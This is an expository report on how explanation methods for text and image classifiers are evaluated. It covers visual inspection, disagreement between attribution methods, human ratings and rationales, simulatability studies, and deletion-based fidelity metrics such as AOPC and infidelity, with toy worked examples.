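The paper calls its ground truth approximate. High accuracy without captions shows that a network can classify images from the object alone, but the network might still favour the caption when one is present. This is a real possibility for the 0% network, where the caption was a perfect cue, but much less likely for the 100% network, where the caption was useless. Yet workers who were shown the 100% network's highlights for cabs perceived no difference in importance between the object and the caption.

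The experiment doesn't show whether the highlights were wrong or the workers misread accurate ones. In either case, the highlights don't help someone who has only the picture. The result also covers only two types of highlight on photographs, and a reader might do better with coloured words.

### When methods disagree

A reader may find one highlight convincing, but has to choose when several methods highlight different words for the same prediction. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), which proposes a test based on planted rules, opens with such a case. It applied four common methods to one prediction by BERT, a transformer, on a film-review sentence containing the word "eastwood". One gradient method gave the word the highest score in the sentence, LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it in the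 middle. A developer who suspected that the model associates certain names with a sentiment could find evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

Some of this conflict may arise because the methods score words differently. The method that ranked "eastwood" first uses the length of the gradient, which can't be negative, whereas LIME's scores can be. A word that pushes strongly against the prediction can therefore come first on one scale and last on the other. Colouring the words doesn't make this difference in scoring obvious.

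Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all of them thought it pointless to compare raw scores from different methods, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

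Krishna and colleagues defined measures based on these habits. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both explanations, and sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign. In the toy model, occlusion and Shapley values both rank "not" first and "good" second by size, so for k = 2 their feature agreement and rank agreement are both 1. Their sign agreement is 0.5, because "good" is negative under occlusion and positive under Shapley values.

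For text, they applied six methods to an LSTM that sorted news items into four topics with 90.67% accuracy. They explained 7,600 predictions and compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average item. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is strict, since moving one word from eleventh place to first changes every rank and reduces agreement to zero. Feature agreement is less strict, but even two closely related methods, the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input, reached only 0.61.

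They then studied how people choose between explanations by showing 25 participants, about half from industry and half from universities, pairs that agreed to varying degrees. The explanations were for a network that predicted the risk of reoffending from seven features. When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, 66.7% of the time it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and 32% were that one explanation matched their intuition better.

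The paper's most quoted figure is that 86% of responses gave either a personal rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. It comes from the 14 participants who said they met the problem in their own work. Seven of them had a rule of thumb, five had no answer and two suggested measuring fidelity. The sample is too small for a precise percentage, but the comments about intuition are revealing. Someone who chooses the explanation that looks right is favouring plausibility, and would have picked the highlight on "dull" over the accurate one on "3/10".

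Disagreement alone does not prove that any of the methods is wrong. Agreement is weak evidence too, since related methods can share a fault.

### How often examples are the only evidence

Nauta and colleagues searched twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. In 33% of them, the only evidence was anecdotal. 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a study with users. Reliance on anecdotes alone declined over the period.

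The 58% overstates how many papers tested fidelity. Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties of a good explanation, and 73 of the papers measured only one. That one was often coherence, meaning agreement with prior knowledge, which this report calls plausibility. A paper can therefore evaluate explanations quantitatively instead of by visual inspection and still measure only their plausibility.

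People who apply existing methods test them less often than people who invent new ones. *What's meant by explainable model* (2023) reviewed 187 application papers and found that 152 (81%) did not evaluate the explanations. Recent reviews in medical imaging found similar gaps. Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, found that 4 of 32 studies measured the quality of their highlights. Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, reviewed 61 studies, of which 27 used qualitative assessment and 8 used quantitative assessment. None of those 8 formally tested fidelity. These reviews cover different fields and use different categories, so together they don't show a trend.

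### Claims that could turn out to be false

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, trace the problems with visual inspection to two assumptions that researchers often leave unchecked: that a method faithfully represents the model, and that the examples shown represent the phenomenon. They compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already believe, and advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a picture feels.

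Their remedy is to state claims that an experiment could refute. For example, they strengthen a vague hypothesis about selective neurons (neurons that respond mainly to one feature, such as curves). The same steps work for the hockey skates.

| Strength | Their example, in brief | The same step for the skates |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | Skates matter to how the network sees pucks |
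| Weak | If selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist | If skates matter, ACD should mark them in some pictures |
| Average | If accuracy requires selectivity, removing selective neurons should lower it | If the network uses skates, painting them out should lower the "puck" score |
| Strong | Accuracy should fall in proportion to a neuron's selectivity, on images with that feature; if combinations of neurons matter more, removing those should do greater damage | The "puck" score should fall in proportion to ACD's score for the skates; if the network relies on the whole rink, removing the ice should do greater damage |

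The published hockey example is at the "weak" step. It shows that ACD marks the skates in at least one picture, and hardly any result could have counted against that. A claim at the "strong" step includes a predicted effect size and a rival with a different prediction, so an experiment could show that ACD's scores are wrong even if the network does use skates.

A claim stated this way can still be hard to test cleanly. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that researchers who intervene on a network's internals come closer to meeting this standard. But it argues that a falsifiable claim about a fault needs a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success, all of which are hard to get with current methods. Removing a phrase raises a similar problem, because the effect depends on the reference input that replaces it.

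### What inspection is good for

Leavitt and Morcos still want researchers to look at examples. They call intuition essential for building understanding, and they want it to lead to hypotheses. Inspection has a good record of producing them. Someone noticed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on message headers by looking at a highlight. Bastings and colleagues list similar finds in medical imaging, where heat maps helped reveal that models relied on doctors' marks or tags. Elsewhere, an image classifier recognised horses by a watermark. Highlights like these are stronger leads than a highlight on "glorious", because readers are unlikely to have read their own expectations into them. Each also suggests an obvious test, which is to remove the highlighted feature and see whether the prediction changes.

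Visual inspection also catches gross failures. For example, noisy heat maps helped prompt Singh and colleagues to revise contextual decomposition. Adebayo and colleagues also relied partly on visual inspection, but they viewed the highlights from a trained network and a random one side by side. Such a comparison can show that a viewer's impression of an explanation is wrong.

Researchers can also inspect examples systematically. Singh and colleagues took a step towards this by using a fixed rule to select the extra trees in their supplement. The rule favoured predictions on which two networks disagreed, so the trees are not a fair sample of ordinary sentences. In a stricter study, researchers would draw sentences at random and write the coding rules in advance. For example, coders might check whether a negated phrase has the opposite sign from the phrase alone. The researchers would also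 mix in trees from randomised networks without telling the coders which were which. If the coders found no failures in 60 randomly drawn trees from the trained network, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its trees contain a failure they would recognise.

Such a study would answer the complaint that authors hand-pick their examples, and better displays might reduce misreading. Even then, an explanation can look right without being true of the model. A method that builds in the rules of English and ignores the network could produce a thousand randomly chosen trees in which "not" reverses "good". Checking whether an explanation is true of the model requires changing the network or its input, or knowing independently how the network computes its output.

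## What human ratings and human labels measure

Scores based on human ratings of explanations, or on human labels used as the right answers, may depend almost entirely on what people find sensible. A score measures fidelity only if it depends on how the model works.

### The survey behind ACD

Singh and colleagues tested ACD on eleven graduate students at their own university, all of whom had taken a machine learning class. The students first had to tell a good network from a damaged copy. To make the copies, the researchers randomised 25% of the weights in the networks for film reviews and handwritten digits, and 0.8% in the ImageNet network. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 79.8% on reviews, from 97.7% to 79.6% on digits and from 42.8% to 32.3% on ImageNet.

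In each comparison, a student saw explanations from both networks for two inputs and picked the network that seemed more accurate. Each network was right about one input and wrong about the other, so students couldn't choose by counting correct predictions. The explanations came from ACD, contextual decomposition, Integrated Gradients or occlusion. Every student made 36 comparisons, three for each method on each of the three datasets.

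- **Film reviews:** students beat chance only with ACD and contextual decomposition. ACD's lead over Integrated Gradients and occlusion was statistically significant, but its lead over contextual decomposition was not.
- **Digits:** ACD did about as well as the other methods.
- **ImageNet:** students beat chance only with ACD, but the p-values for its leads were between 0.07 and 0.15, short of the usual threshold of 0.05.

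These results are little evidence of whether the tree itself helps. On film reviews, ACD did not do significantly better than the older method that gives the same kind of score without a tree. The samples are also small, with 33 answers for each combination of method and dataset, and 33 coin flips can land 15 percentage points away from 50% by chance.

The task does test whether an explanation depends on the model. A method that ignored the network would produce the same picture for both copies, and students could only guess. In that respect the task is a mild version of the randomisation test by Adebayo and colleagues, with a person making the comparison. But a method whose pictures became visibly messier whenever someone disturbed the weights would do well even if it credited the wrong words.

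For the second task, students ranked the four methods' explanations of the same prediction by how much each made them trust the model. They ranked explanations for three examples per dataset, all of which the good model had classified correctly, and the instructions told them that the explanations came from that model. ACD's average rank on ImageNet was 3.5, where 4 is best. Its lead over every other method was significant on ImageNet and film reviews (p < 0.005), but on digits only its lead over occlusion was significant.

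Jin and colleagues used the same ranking task to compare their own methods with earlier ones. This time, for a BERT model of film reviews, raters ranked their Sampling and Occlusion method significantly higher than ACD.

ACD won more clearly in the trust rankings than in the first task, but the rankings are weaker evidence of fidelity. All four explanations described the same prediction by the same network, and the students had no independent knowledge of how the network made it, so they could only favour the explanation that best matched their idea of a good network. When a model is flawed, the true explanation can deserve the lowest trust ranking. For the invented model that looks only at a review's rating, the accurate highlight on "3/10" would rightly reduce a reader's trust.

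### Phrase scores compared with human labels

Jin and colleagues also evaluated explanations without asking people to rate them. SST-2, a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, includes a human sentiment score for every phrase in each sentence's parse tree. They trained BERT and an LSTM without these phrase scores, then calculated how closely each explanation method's scores correlated with the human scores.

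For single words, the standard was a separate linear model, which gives each word one fixed coefficient and adds up the coefficients. The table shows the correlations for seven of the methods.

| Method | Phrases, BERT | Words, BERT | Phrases, LSTM | Words, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and Occlusion | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Sampling and Contextual Decomposition | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
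| GradSHAP | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Direct Feed | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Occlusion | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| ACD | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

Direct Feed gives the model the phrase alone and uses the output as the score. GradSHAP combines Integrated Gradients with Shapley values. It is additive, meaning a phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores, so it cannot represent interactions between words. Yet its phrase correlation on BERT is 0.60, far above ACD's. A method can evidently do well on this measure without showing how words combine.

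Agreement with human labels cannot measure fidelity, because an explanation can get a perfect score without using any information about the model. A lookup table that returned the human label for each phrase would score 1.0 whether the model being explained was an LSTM, a damaged copy of it or a network with random weights.

The word correlations have the same defect, since copying the linear model's coefficients would also score 1.0. They may also favour methods that average over contexts, as Sampling and Occlusion does, because a fixed coefficient cannot reflect the different effects of "good" in "very good" and "not good". Jin and colleagues checked this by averaging every method's scores over all occurrences of a word. Contextual decomposition rose from 0.23 to 0.36 on BERT, but Sampling and Occlusion still ranked first at 0.63.

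### What accuracy adds

Human labels can be partial evidence about how a model works when the model is accurate. Jin and colleagues' BERT model classified 92% of sentences correctly. It would be unlikely to do so if it treated "grotesque" as praise, so an explanation method that gave "grotesque" a high positive score would probably be wrong about the model.

The table gives some support for this. The LSTM, at 82% accuracy, is less accurate than BERT, but contextual decomposition agrees with the human phrase labels better on the LSTM (0.47) than on BERT (0.31). Sampling and Occlusion agrees with them better on BERT. If the correlations reflected only how closely each model's treatment of phrases matches people's, both methods should score higher on the same model. The drop for contextual decomposition therefore suggests a problem with the method on BERT, though the labels can't show what it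 is.

In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) provide more direct evidence. They gave GPT-4 a text and its label, but no access to the classifier, and asked it to rank the words by importance. They then ran deletion tests, which remove or keep the highest-ranked words and measure the change in the classifier's output. GPT-4's rankings beat gradient and attention methods on most of these tests. For a BERT model that sorted newsgroup messages, removing GPT-4's top words changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.58, compared with 0.22 for Integrated Gradients and 0.89 for Shapley values.

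The words that seem important to an informed reader are often important to a classifier too. But GPT-4 had no information about this classifier, so its rankings would have been the same even if the classifier had used a false cue to reach the same label.

Comparisons with annotated data assume that a model that predicts accurately uses the intended reasons, as DFKI notes. Its catalogue also repeats a recommendation to score only predictions that are correct and sufficiently confident. This removes some obvious mismatches, but it also removes the errors that a developer most wants to explain. A correct prediction also doesn't guarantee a sensible reason. Ross and colleagues' film-review model was accurate, yet the numerical rating alone could change its prediction.

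Suppose people score "great", "good", "sleep", "dull" and "awful" at 2, 1, 0, -1 and -2. The model gives the same scores except for "sleep", which it wrongly treats as -3. An explanation that reported the model's five values exactly would have a correlation of 0.76 with the human scores. A lookup table of the human scores would have a correlation of 1.0, but it would not reveal the model's error on "sleep".

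Jin and colleagues created a real case of this kind by training an LSTM on the usual sentences and also on single words with the labels reversed. Its accuracy matched the original LSTM's, but Direct Feed's word correlation fell from 0.68 to -0.38 and its phrase correlation from 0.56 to 0.09. The correlations for both sampling methods stayed above 0.60 for words and 0.55 for phrases.

They take this as a warning that Direct Feed can mislead, because it relies on the model behaving reasonably on fragments. That criticism is fair if the question is how a word acts inside a sentence. But Direct Feed gives the model's exact output for a word on its own, and this model had learned to reverse those outputs. The correlation fell to -0.38 because Direct Feed reflected that reversal. Direct Feed would therefore have been the better method for someone who needed to know how the model would handle one-word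 reviews.

### Passages that people mark as evidence

Many datasets contain human rationales, which are the words or passages that people marked as support for an answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought seven of them together, with tasks that include film reviews, fact checking and questions about clinical trials. One of their measures rewards an explanation for ranking the marked words above the unmarked ones. On the six datasets where they measured agreement between annotators, it was substantial or better, with Cohen's kappa between 0.62 and 0.85. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)

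Annotators can agree closely about what supports an answer without knowing anything about a model. DeYoung and colleagues note that agreement with human rationales measures plausibility and does not establish that the model relied on the words in those rationales, so their benchmark includes separate deletion tests.

According to *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), the workers who annotated CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions, had to highlight words that justified the correct answer. Their highlights therefore justify that answer even when a model picks a different one.

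In e-SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, annotators could highlight evidence only in the second sentence of a pair if that sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it. A method that correctly reported a model's use of the first sentence on these pairs would therefore score lower against the human highlights.

DeYoung and colleagues' results show that an explanation can agree well with human evidence without picking out the words that most affect the model's output, and vice versa. On the clinical-trial data, attention weights, which a network uses to combine its representations of the words, ranked the human evidence far better than a random ordering did (0.51 against 0.01). But removing the words with the highest weights affected the output no more than removing random words. That model was weak, so it may have made little use of the evidence. On CoS-E, LIME agreed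 with people slightly less than a random ordering did, yet removing its top-ranked words had about three times the effect of removing random ones.

In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) found a similar trade-off for interactions. They tested explanations of BERT and BART, another transformer, on tasks that compare two pieces of text. Some explanations scored single tokens, and others scored pairs of tokens or pairs of longer spans, with one from each text. The pairs agreed with human annotations better than single tokens, which often did worse than a random selection. But removing the tokens in the top-ranked span pairs changed fewer predictions than removing the same number of top-ranked single tokens. Sun and colleagues suggest that the extra words make a span more coherent to a reader without contributing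 to the prediction.

Human rationales are more useful for judging models that select a passage first and then predict from that passage alone. DeYoung and colleagues treat the selected passages as faithful by construction, because the part of the model that makes the prediction receives nothing else. Agreement with human rationales then shows whether the model uses the evidence a person would use. Training one such model on human rationales raised its word-level overlap score on e-SNLI from 0.38 to 0.69.

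### Predicting the model's output

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its outputs on new inputs. Researchers can test an explanation by measuring whether it improves those predictions. The right answers in this test are the model's outputs, so a table of human labels does not guarantee a perfect score.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two such tests. The forward test has four steps.

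1. Participants study 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the original 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the output for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants see an input, its label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input. They predict the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

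Participants never see explanations for the inputs they are tested on, so the explanations can't reveal the answer. In the forward test, the model is wrong on half the inputs, so always giving the true label would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, the edit changes the model's prediction half the time. Participants also have to answer every question, so a method gains nothing from explanations that apply to only a few inputs.

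Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. One model classified film-review excerpts, and the other predicted income from tabular data. The five explanation methods were LIME; Anchor, which gives rules; a path of edits to the nearest different prediction; a prototype model, which compares the input with known examples; and a combination of the other four.

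LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of 8.8 points. The prototype method raised counterfactual accuracy by 9.5 points across both datasets. Hase and Bansal made twenty comparisons and found no other significant effects. Chance alone would be expected to produce about one significant result in twenty.

For film reviews, LIME's estimated gain was 1 point, with a margin of 9.6. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit, but it isn't good evidence of one.

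One item shows how the test can expose a poor explanation. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. When an edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", the prediction became negative. LIME had listed all three changed words, but with weights below 0.04, compared with a constant of 0.91. Participants could not have predicted the flip from those numbers, and only 7 of 13 responses were correct after they had seen explanations.

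The participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model made its prediction. The ratings did not predict success. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between -2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. LIME had the highest average rating on that dataset, although its gain in accuracy was only about 1 point. Hase and Bansal note that they haven't ruled out a relationship, but the result is a clear reason not to use ratings like those in the trust surveys as a substitute for a test.

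Simulatability is still an indirect measure of fidelity. An accurate explanation can fail because it is hard to read or remember, and some participants struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples. Many of the edited reviews were also sentences that no real critic would write. Hase and Bansal defend including them, arguing that the model will produce some output for any input.

### Language models as the predictor

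Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have used another model in place of the person. Sun and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture as the original to reproduce the original's predictions. Span pairs helped the second network most in 9 of 12 settings, raising F1, a measure of accuracy, by up to 7.9 points.

But the second network also received explanations of the test inputs, which Hase and Bansal's forward test avoids. The choice of highlighted words can reveal the prediction. For example, an explainer could highlight the first word for one class and the last word for the other, and the second network would soon learn to infer the prediction from the position of the highlighted word.

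A general-purpose language model needs no training of this kind, but it already has its own knowledge of the task. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, which were again wrong on half the test inputs. On several datasets, the predictors scored above 0.7 when given only a task description and the class names. Always giving the true label would score 0.5, so the predictors must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. LIME explanations gave the main predictor a small but significant gain.

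One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_1", which forces the predictor to learn from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues then added a dummy explanation that only revealed which real class each label stood for. It again worked as a lookup table, which the test was designed to exclude. It contained nothing about how the classifier worked, but it outscored every genuine concept-based method they tested. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and ran without reasoning, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

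Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a stronger predictor, GPT-5-mini, and found larger effects. They asked three open-weight models questions about Wikipedia passages, and the predictor guessed each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The attributions came from MExGen. Showing the predictor the single most important token changed the share of exactly correct guesses by between -1.1 and 0.6 percentage points. Showing it the most important sentence raised that share by 9.9 to 16.9 points, and showing it the model's own step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18.4 to 24.0 points.

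Some of that gain depends little on which model is being predicted. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. About three quarters of the gain carried over to the other models, presumably because the reasoning contained useful information about the passage. The remaining 6 points are better evidence of something specific to Llama.

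Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, changed the model being explained to separate the two kinds of knowledge. A language model first explained classifiers for diabetes, credit and reoffending without explanation tools. A second language model used the explanations to predict how edits would move the classifiers' outputs, and scored 0.74, where chance is 0.5. The researchers then removed each classifier's most important feature, such as blood glucose, and retrained it. The score fell to 0.60 according to the paper's results table, or 0.68 according to its text. Their method, which tests each claim in a draft explanation by running the classifier, scored 0.70 before the change and 0.71 after it.

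Kim and colleagues also explained programs trained to play a survival game with unusual goals, such as never attacking monsters. An evaluator model drew five predictions from each explanation, and the researchers ran the program to check them. Explanations written without tools scored 0.14, and those with tested claims scored 0.46. Because the predictions depend on the explanation, one that makes a few simple claims may face an easier test than one that describes a whole strategy. Kim and colleagues have not yet checked whether the better-scoring explanations help people predict what the programs will do.

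## What happens when the highlighted words are removed

Testers can check a highlight by removing the highlighted words and running the model on the remaining text. If those words were behind the prediction, removing them should change it. The test uses the model's own outputs as ground truth, so testers don't need to know beforehand how the model works, and the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the highlight.

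Removing words can reveal model behaviour that few readers would guess. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about short passages, and reached 65.7% accuracy. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model kept its original answer on 64% of the items. For many of these items, an explanation that highlighted nothing in the question could therefore be correct, even though it would look absurd to a reader.

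### The measures

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the common pair of removal tests. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) - p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) - p(r alone)

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because the prediction needs those words, and sufficiency near zero, because those words are enough. Suppose a classifier rates "A dull and lifeless film" as negative with probability 0.95, and gives these invented probabilities when words are missing:

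| Highlight | p without it | Comprehensiveness | p of it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| dull | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| dull, lifeless | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| the whole sentence | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

"Dull" alone is almost enough to produce the prediction, but removing it makes little difference because "lifeless" is still there. Low comprehensiveness therefore doesn't prove that a highlight is wrong. Highlighting every word, as in the last row, gives the best score on both measures but explains nothing, so a fair comparison has to keep the number of highlighted words fixed.

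The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) applies the removal half of this test to a whole dataset. The tester ranks each text's words by their scores, removes the top k% and averages the fall in probability over N texts:

AOPC(k) = (1/N) Σ [p(xᵢ) - p(xᵢ without its top k%)]

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is named for a plot of the probability as more and more words are removed. The faster the curve falls, the larger the area above it. Many papers report only one or two values of k, in which case AOPC is just the average comprehensiveness at those values.

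The log-odds score replaces the top r% of words with padding and takes the logarithm of a ratio:

log-odds(r) = (1/N) Σ log [p(xᵢ with its top r% padded) / p(xᵢ)]

Lower log-odds scores are better. Despite the name, the formula compares probabilities, not odds. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 both score -0.69, whereas AOPC counts the first as four times as large. The choice of metric can change how the methods rank. When Chen and colleagues explained BERT on the SST film reviews, occlusion of single words ranked second of seven methods by AOPC and sixth by log-odds. Some of that difference may come from deleting words in one test and replacing them with padding in the other.

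These measures use only the order of the scores. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also checks their sizes. For removals, it takes random sets of words R and compares the sum of their scores aᵢ with the actual change in the output f:

infidelity = average over R of [Σ aᵢ - (f(x) - f(x without R))]²

An infidelity of zero means that the scores predict the effect of every removal exactly. For "not very good" in the toy model, with all seven possible removals equally likely, Shapley values have an infidelity of 3.1 and occlusion scores have 9.4. If the tester removes only one word at a time, the infidelity of occlusion scores drops to 0 and that of Shapley values rises to 4.7. The model and the explanations stay the same, so the choice of removals alone determines which method has the lower infidelity.

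### How phrase hierarchies scored

Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE on an LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT, using reviews from SST and IMDB. HEDGE had the best AOPC and log-odds scores in all six combinations of model and dataset after the top 20% of words were removed. Its lead in AOPC over the next method was between 0.007 and 0.015 on SST and between 0.012 and 0.056 on IMDB.

To compare HEDGE with word-level methods, the researchers used the word scores from the bottom of each tree, where HEDGE runs the model on one word at a time. The results show that this keep-only score ranks words well, but they are not evidence for the tree, because the comparison did not use its phrases or cuts.

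Contextual decomposition, which appears only in the LSTM results, had the lowest AOPC on IMDB (0.495). The paper calls it the worst method at identifying important words, but KernelSHAP scored lower on SST (0.360, compared with 0.384 for contextual decomposition).

Chen and colleagues devised one test for phrases, the cohesion score. They take the highest-scoring phrase out of a sentence, put its words back one by one at random positions, and measure how far the probability of the predicted class falls. They average this drop over 100 shuffles per sentence. If the words work together as a phrase, scattering them should lower the probability.

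For the LSTM, HEDGE's phrases had cohesion scores of 0.020 on SST and 0.050 on IMDB, compared with 0.015 and 0.038 for ACD's. For BERT, HEDGE's phrases scored 0.124 and 0.103, which suggests that BERT is more sensitive to word order. The comparison with ACD is harder to interpret because a longer phrase puts more words out of place. Both methods can return very long phrases, so the researchers capped them at five words in a separate study with people, but they mention no cap for the cohesion score. Scattered words can also break up other phrases, for instance when "not" lands in front of a different adjective. Shuffling random phrases of the same length would show how much of the score comes from disorder alone.

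In their paper on merging words that are not adjacent, Ju and colleagues used AOPC to compare several trees directly. A deletion test needs a ranked list of words, so they flattened the trees by dividing each cluster's score equally among its words and skipping any cluster that contained one they had already chosen. They removed the same number of words for every method. The models were BERT classifiers for SST-2 and MNLI, a natural language inference dataset.

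The probability fell by an average of 62.8 points for the paper's own method, 56.2 for LIME, 54.7 for HEDGE, 52.5 for occlusion and 47.9 for ACD. These averages cover both datasets, two removal rates (10% and 20%) and two kinds of removal (deletion and padding). Two of the three methods that build trees, HEDGE and ACD, did worse than LIME, which doesn't build one, and ACD also did worse than occluding single words. The paper's own method led in every column except one, where LIME was half a point ahead.

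A tree offers more groups to choose from than a list of words, and that alone might help. Ju and colleagues tested this by merging clusters at random. The random trees did slightly better than single words on SST-2 at some removal rates and no better on MNLI. Trees that could merge only adjacent words clearly beat both, and unrestricted trees did better still. Of these results, this is the best evidence that the choice of groups matters, although it concerns which words belong together and not how they combine.

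Such rankings don't always carry over from one paper to the next. When Chen and colleagues deleted 20% of the words from SST reviews for BERT, LIME scored 0.134, the lowest of seven methods. In Ju and colleagues' version of the same test, it scored 0.497, ahead of HEDGE. Each group trained its own models, and the two may have given LIME different numbers of samples. Differences in set-up changed LIME's score by more than the gap between most methods.

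Length was a bigger problem for Sun and colleagues, who compared explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans. Removing one explanation of each kind would favour the span pairs because they contain more tokens, which is also why the whole sentence scored best in the table above. For each input, the researchers therefore counted the distinct tokens in the top k span pairs, then went down the other two rankings until they had the same number of tokens. They also removed randomly chosen tokens as a baseline.

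The evaluation counted only changes in the predicted class, so in a two-class task it would miss a fall in that class's probability from 0.95 to 0.55. Across 12 settings (two datasets, two models and three underlying attribution methods), single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven, token pairs in five and span pairs in none. Span pairs had the best sufficiency in seven settings and single tokens in three.

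Sun and colleagues attribute the sufficiency result to the coherence of spans, which gives the model more meaningful text. Even if they are right, spans may not explain the original prediction any better, because a classifier may handle an unbroken fragment better than the same number of scattered words. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with longer inputs, neither kind of pair reliably beat random tokens on sufficiency.

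Equalising the counts makes the comparison fair, but it also reduces every explanation to a set of tokens, so the test doesn't measure whether the method paired them correctly. An explanation that included the right tokens would score just as well even if every pairing were wrong.

### Predicting the output on random masks

SPEX can face a stricter test, because the tester can run the model on any masked text and check what the SPEX formula predicted. Kang and colleagues did this with 10,000 random masks for each input and summarised the errors as

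R² = 1 - Σ [f̂(S) - f(S)]² / Σ [f(S) - f̄]²

where S is the set of words kept, f̂ is the formula's prediction and f̄ is the model's average output. A perfect formula scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. In the toy model, the best additive fit has an R² of 0.67. Adding a single term for "not" and "good" together raises it to 0.96. The test therefore rewards a method for finding the right interaction and giving it the right size, which deletion tests don't do.

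Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with a small BERT-like classifier, and on two question-answering datasets with a Llama model. On long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each feature separately. On short inputs, where methods that list every interaction can still run, it roughly matched the best of them.

SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs per explanation, about 20,000 for an input of 100 features. *ProxySPEX* cuts this by a factor of about ten. It masks the input at random, trains a set of small decision trees to imitate the model's outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. On 1,000 fresh masks per input, it predicted the model's outputs better than LASSO, a penalised additive fit, and it kept improving with more training masks after LASSO had levelled off. SPEX needed many model runs to match LASSO.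 In a removal test with fewer runs, SPEX beat LASSO only on film reviews.

Decision trees suit this task because large interactions tend to contain smaller ones. The researchers took the k strongest terms in a formula, removed each feature in turn from each term, and counted how often the remaining set was also among the k strongest. This happened more than 80% of the time on 20 film reviews and 20 image captions. The result gives some support to the idea behind phrase hierarchies, that large groups are built from smaller ones. But the groups here can overlap and skip words, so the result does not show that a single tree of adjacent phrases could represent them.

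The R² test also barely covers small edits to a review. A random mask keeps each word with probability one half, so for a review of 256 words, nearly every mask keeps between 104 and 152 of them. The score therefore depends almost entirely on reviews with about half their words missing. A formula could score well on these and still predict incorrectly what happens when someone deletes a single "not" from the intact review. Testing lightly masked texts separately would measure this kind of error.

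### Texts with holes in them

Removing "dull" from "A dull and lifeless film" leaves "A and lifeless film", and a classifier is unlikely to have seen similar text in training. If its output falls, the cause may be the missing word or the broken sentence. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues trace this objection to Hooker and colleagues (2019) and cite later work that searched directly for the order of removals that changes the prediction most. An order found this way gets an excellent deletion score because it disrupts the model, even though it doesn't describe how the model reached its prediction.

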